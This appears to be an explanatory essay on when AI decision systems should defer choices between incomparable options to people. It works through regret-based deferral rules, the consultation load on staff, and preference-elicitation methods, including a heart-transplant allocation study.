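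A more cautious system compares the fee with its maximum regret rather than an average. Across the permissible weights, that maximum is 0.08 whether the system picks A (at a weight of 0.4) or B (at 0.6). This is more than the fee, so the system defers. *UCP-Networks* (2013) calls the maximum-regret criterion reasonable when there is no information about how likely the different weights are.

The maximum-regret rule defers here only because the system has to commit to one option. If the system could toss a coin, it would pick the worse option half the time, for an average regret of 0.04 at a weight of either 0.4 or 0.6. That is below the fee of 0.05, so a coin toss is better than asking by this measure.

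Finally, an organisation can reserve all such choices for people. The system then defers whenever the permissible weights disagree, whatever the fee.

| Rule | Measured value of asking | Defers at a fee of 0.05? | What it assumes about the person's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0 | No | There is one exact trade-off, and the system knows it |
| Uniform prior | 0.02 | No | There is one exact trade-off, and every permissible weight is equally likely to be it |
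| Maximum regret | 0.08 | Yes | There is one exact trade-off, and nothing is known about which weights are likelier |
| Reserved for humans | None | Yes | The choice belongs to a person, whether or not she has an exact trade-off |

The uniform prior and maximum regret calculations both measure the value of learning the right weight, but if the whole range is permissible, there is no single right weight to learn. The figure of 0.08 then shows only how far one permissible view can disagree with the system's choice. Neither calculation estimates how likely the person is to form a more exact preference when asked. Reserving the choice for people avoids this problem, but the rule keeps deferring choices to them even when they have run out of time.

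### How many cases would need a human

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 choices a day, each between two options, and its staff have time for 40.

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how often one of two random options dominates the other. If there are no ties and the objectives are independent, each objective is equally likely to favour either option. With *d* objectives, the chance that all of them favour the same option is 2^(1−*d*), so the chance that neither option dominates is

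1 − 2^(1−*d*).

Suppose that each of two options is equally likely to be better on any given objective, independently of the other objectives. The chance that neither option is better on every objective is then 50% for two objectives, 75% for three and 97% for six. If every way of weighting the objectives were permissible, all such pairs would be incomparable, and with two objectives about 500 of every 1,000 choices would go to a person.

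Most people's values rule out extreme weights, which lowers the load. Suppose there are two objectives, and the differences between the options on them are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If the permissible weights form a range of width *r* around 0.5, the share of incomparable pairs is

2 × arctan(*r*) / 180°.

To see why, we can draw the two differences as an arrow on a plane. The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. At each end of the range of weights, the options tie along a line, and they are incomparable when the arrow points between the two lines. For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the angle between the lines is 22.6° out of 180°, so the options are incomparable in 12.6% of cases.

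| Permissible weights | Share incomparable | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 3.8% | 38 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 6.3% | 63 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12.6% | 126 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24.2% | 242 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 500 |

If the weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, deferring every incomparable choice to staff would create 126 consultations a day. Staff can handle only 40, so the backlog would grow by 86 a day. They could keep up only if the range were narrowed to about 0.47 to 0.53.

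Real objectives often conflict, as effectiveness and narrow spectrum do for antibiotics. Allmendinger and colleagues note that negative correlation between objectives makes dominance rarer. In the model above, a correlation of −0.5 between the two differences raises the incomparable share from 12.6% to about 21%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to about 7%.

The load also depends on the rule. Suppose that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the permissible weights again run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the fee is 0.05. With fixed weights, the system defers no cases. It also defers none with the uniform prior, because with scores between 0 and 1 and this range of weights, the expected value of information never exceeds 0.05. It defers about 33 cases under the maximum-regret rule, which fits within the 40 places, and 126 if the choices are reserved for people.

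An agent can face several choices between incomparable options in one long task. *Morae* (2025), which describes an assistant that pauses for its user's choices while operating software, warns that a request with several objectives may require the user's preference at many points. If a task contains ten independent choices and each has a 12.6% chance of involving incomparable options, the chance that at least one does is 74%. In the data collected for *Morae*, though, most tasks needed no further questions after the agent had cleared up one ambiguity.

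### Choosing which cases to ask about

With 126 incomparable cases and 40 places, the organisation could rank the cases by maximum regret. Suppose one option is ahead by 0.02 at one end of the weight range and behind by 0.30 at the other. Choosing its rival has a maximum regret of only 0.02, so this case ranks well below the choice between A and B. In the normal model, the 40 cases with the most regret account for about 64% of the total, compared with about 32% for 40 cases chosen at random. A fee of about 0.044, the shadow price of the 40 places, would select roughly the same cases.

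The ranking makes sense only if scores mean the same thing in every case. A regret of 0.08 on a holiday should not have the same priority as a regret of 0.08 on a liver transplant. One remedy is to multiply each regret by the stakes, but then someone has to decide how many times more a transplant matters than a holiday. An organisation could avoid choosing that number by ranking kinds of decisions instead, with medical choices first and purchases last, and using regret only within each kind.

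The order in which people answer the chosen questions also matters. Wang and colleagues show that when every remaining question needs the human and the agents have no other work, she should answer the one with the highest cost of delay first. If three questions cost 5, 3 and 1 per period until answered, and each takes one period to answer, this order costs 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 14, while the reverse order costs 22. A minor choice that is holding up a large project may therefore deserve an earlier answer than a more serious one that can wait.

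Incomparable cases also compete with uncertain ones for consultation places. If a radiologist uses a place on a hard trade-off, she can't use it on a mammogram where she would lower the chance of error by 0.30. Ranking both kinds of cases together would treat a regret of 0.08 as equivalent to 0.08 fewer expected errors, although neither choice is an error when the options are incomparable. The organisation can reserve places for each kind, but then it has to decide how many value trade-offs are worth one prevented error.

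### Defaults and random choices

The remaining 86 cases still need a decision. Benavoli and colleagues' robot takes no action when it is undecided, but taking no action does not help a patient who needs a drug today.

A safe default is quick and predictable. The system might always choose the first-line antibiotic, or whichever option is easiest to reverse, which also leaves people time to reconsider. But a default can push every case in the same direction. If all 86 cases were like the choice between A and B and the default were always B, the average result would be 0.4 on the first objective and 0.7 on the second. At a weight of 0.6, the loss would be 0.08 on every case.

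Picking at random spreads the results more evenly. Over many such cases, the averages would be close to 0.6 and 0.5, and the average regret would be about 0.04 at either end of the range of weights. But random picks can work badly when the cases differ. The table covers two choices, each between an option that favours the first objective and one that favours the second, and shows the effect of picking the option that favours the first.

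| Case | Effect on the first objective | Effect on the second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +0.35 | −0.40 |

Both pairs are incomparable with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. If the system tosses a separate coin for each case, there is a one in four chance that it favours the first objective only in case 2. Favouring the first objective only in case 1 would have gained 0.05 more on the first objective and given up 0.05 less on the second, so two permissible picks can together produce a dominated result. Keeping the status quo can do the same if the status quo favours different objectives in different cases.

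Using one permissible weight for all the cases avoids this. At a weight of 0.5, the system favours the first objective in case 1 and the second in case 2. More generally, a system that maximises the same weighted score in every case can't end up with a dominated total, as long as both weights are positive. The antibiotic system performs this calculation. But it matters who chose the weight and whether they knew its consequences.

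### Asking once for many cases

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the trade-offs for donated hearts in advance. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of choosing between two patients. In one question, the second system gained 0.7 more years of life per donor and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave transplants to 55 fewer people from disadvantaged communities.

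Each comparison rules out some weights on the six objectives, and the method picks the next question to narrow the remaining weights as quickly as possible. The 26 participants came from academic communities and needed about 40 questions each, or about 1,035 in total. At 40 answers a day, that is about 26 days' work, after which the policy needs no further questions.

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation with records from April to December 2019, the policy reached 95% of the score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Most of this improvement did not depend on the exact weights, because a simple rule that always maximised years of life reached 92%. The trained policy gained slightly fewer years of life than that rule but gave transplants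 to 66.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities instead of 60.8%.

The learned weights described people's preferences only roughly. They predicted 75.8% of each participant's answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Language models that saw the participants' earlier answers and written explanations did no better than the weights, so the researchers found no way to replace the questions with a model's predictions.

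Participants answered "too close to call" to only 12 of the 260 further questions, or 4.6%. With six objectives, one random option almost never dominates another, so treating every pair without dominance as incomparable would greatly overstate how often people are unable to choose. The true number of incomparable pairs could be higher if some participants picked arbitrarily, or lower if the options in some of the 12 pairs were equally good. The method treats all 12 as near ties because it assumes that each participant has one exact set of weights.

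Averaging also hides disagreement. The average weight on years of life was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. A policy based on the average can conflict with the values of many people it affects, even if each person's preferences are exact. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the average as one of many ways to combine the weights.

### Questions that stop at the right point

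Several older methods reduce the number of questions by using maximum regret. *RIGA* (2023) describes the usual procedure:

1. Keep every set of weights that fits the answers so far.
2. Find the option with the lowest maximum regret over those weights, which is called the minimax regret.
3. Recommend that option if its regret is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise ask another question and start again.

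If the system knows nothing about the weights, the minimax regret for A and B is 0.40. It falls to 0.08 once the person's answers narrow the weight on the first objective to between 0.4 and 0.6. If every weight in that range is permissible, the person can't be more exact, so a procedure with a tolerance of 0.05 would keep asking forever. *UCP-Networks* adds a condition that ends the questions when none would lower the regret by more than the cost of asking it. The procedure then stops with a regret of 0.08, which no question about the person's existing values can remove.

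Arbitrary answers can also contradict each other. Suppose she picks A over B, from which the system infers that the weight is at least 0.5. In another pair she picks an option that is better only at weights below 0.45. No weight fits both answers. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) criticises minimax-regret methods for assuming that such contradictions never occur, and for being too slow to use in a live conversation. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) instead assigns probabilities to the weights and uses expected regret. A contradiction can then change the probabilities without eliminating every weight, but the method still assumes that one weight is correct.

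Low regret in one choice also doesn't guarantee a good policy for later ones. If the person sincerely prefers A to B, the weight is between 0.5 and 0.6 and the regret of choosing A is zero. The next choice might be between C, which scores 0.70 and 0.20, and D, which scores 0.25 and 0.75. C is better only if the weight is above 0.55, so the earlier answer doesn't settle the choice, and the regret is 0.05 whichever option the system picks. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore try to learn the weights themselves, using hypothetical results that need not be achievable today. The weights still apply if the supply of hearts or the available policies change.

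More objectives make the weights more expensive to learn. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tries to limit the cost of training language models for several objectives by choosing which pair of answers to show people and which objective to ask about. A person who compares two answers on one objective doesn't have to make a trade-off, so incomparability between the objectives can't affect her answer. But someone still has to decide how to combine the objectives.

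Tests with assigned goals avoid that decision too. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 participants chose computer-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. The researchers told them which balance to aim for, so the study tested how well people can communicate a trade-off and did not test whether they had one of their own.

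### When there is no time to ask

A rough calculation supports Wang's objection to handing every hard choice in a self-driving car to a person. Suppose the car selects a path ten times a second, and 12.6% of those selections are between incomparable paths. The car would then refer about 4,500 choices an hour to its passenger. Many would repeat the same trade-off, but she couldn't answer even the first before the car had to move.

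Delay can rule out a consultation in slower work too. In the example with A and B, the benefit of asking under the maximum-regret rule is 0.08 and the fee is 0.05, which leaves a net benefit of 0.03. If each minute of waiting reduces this by 0.02, asking is no longer worthwhile when the answer takes more than a minute and a half.

Sometimes the agent should ask earlier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deferring is most valuable before an agent commits to a course of action, and may become less so as the effects of its actions build up. For example, an agent that needs a person to choose between two holidays should ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket. By waiting, the agent may learn whether it needs help at all, but it risks taking a step that it can't undo.

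For a car, someone has to settle the trade-off before the journey, as engineers do now when they tune its weights. Wang observes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. A regulator or the public could instead compare the expected results of several complete driving policies, as the participants in the heart study did, and choose one. The car would make the same calculations as before and would never need to ask its passenger about the trade-offs the policy covers.
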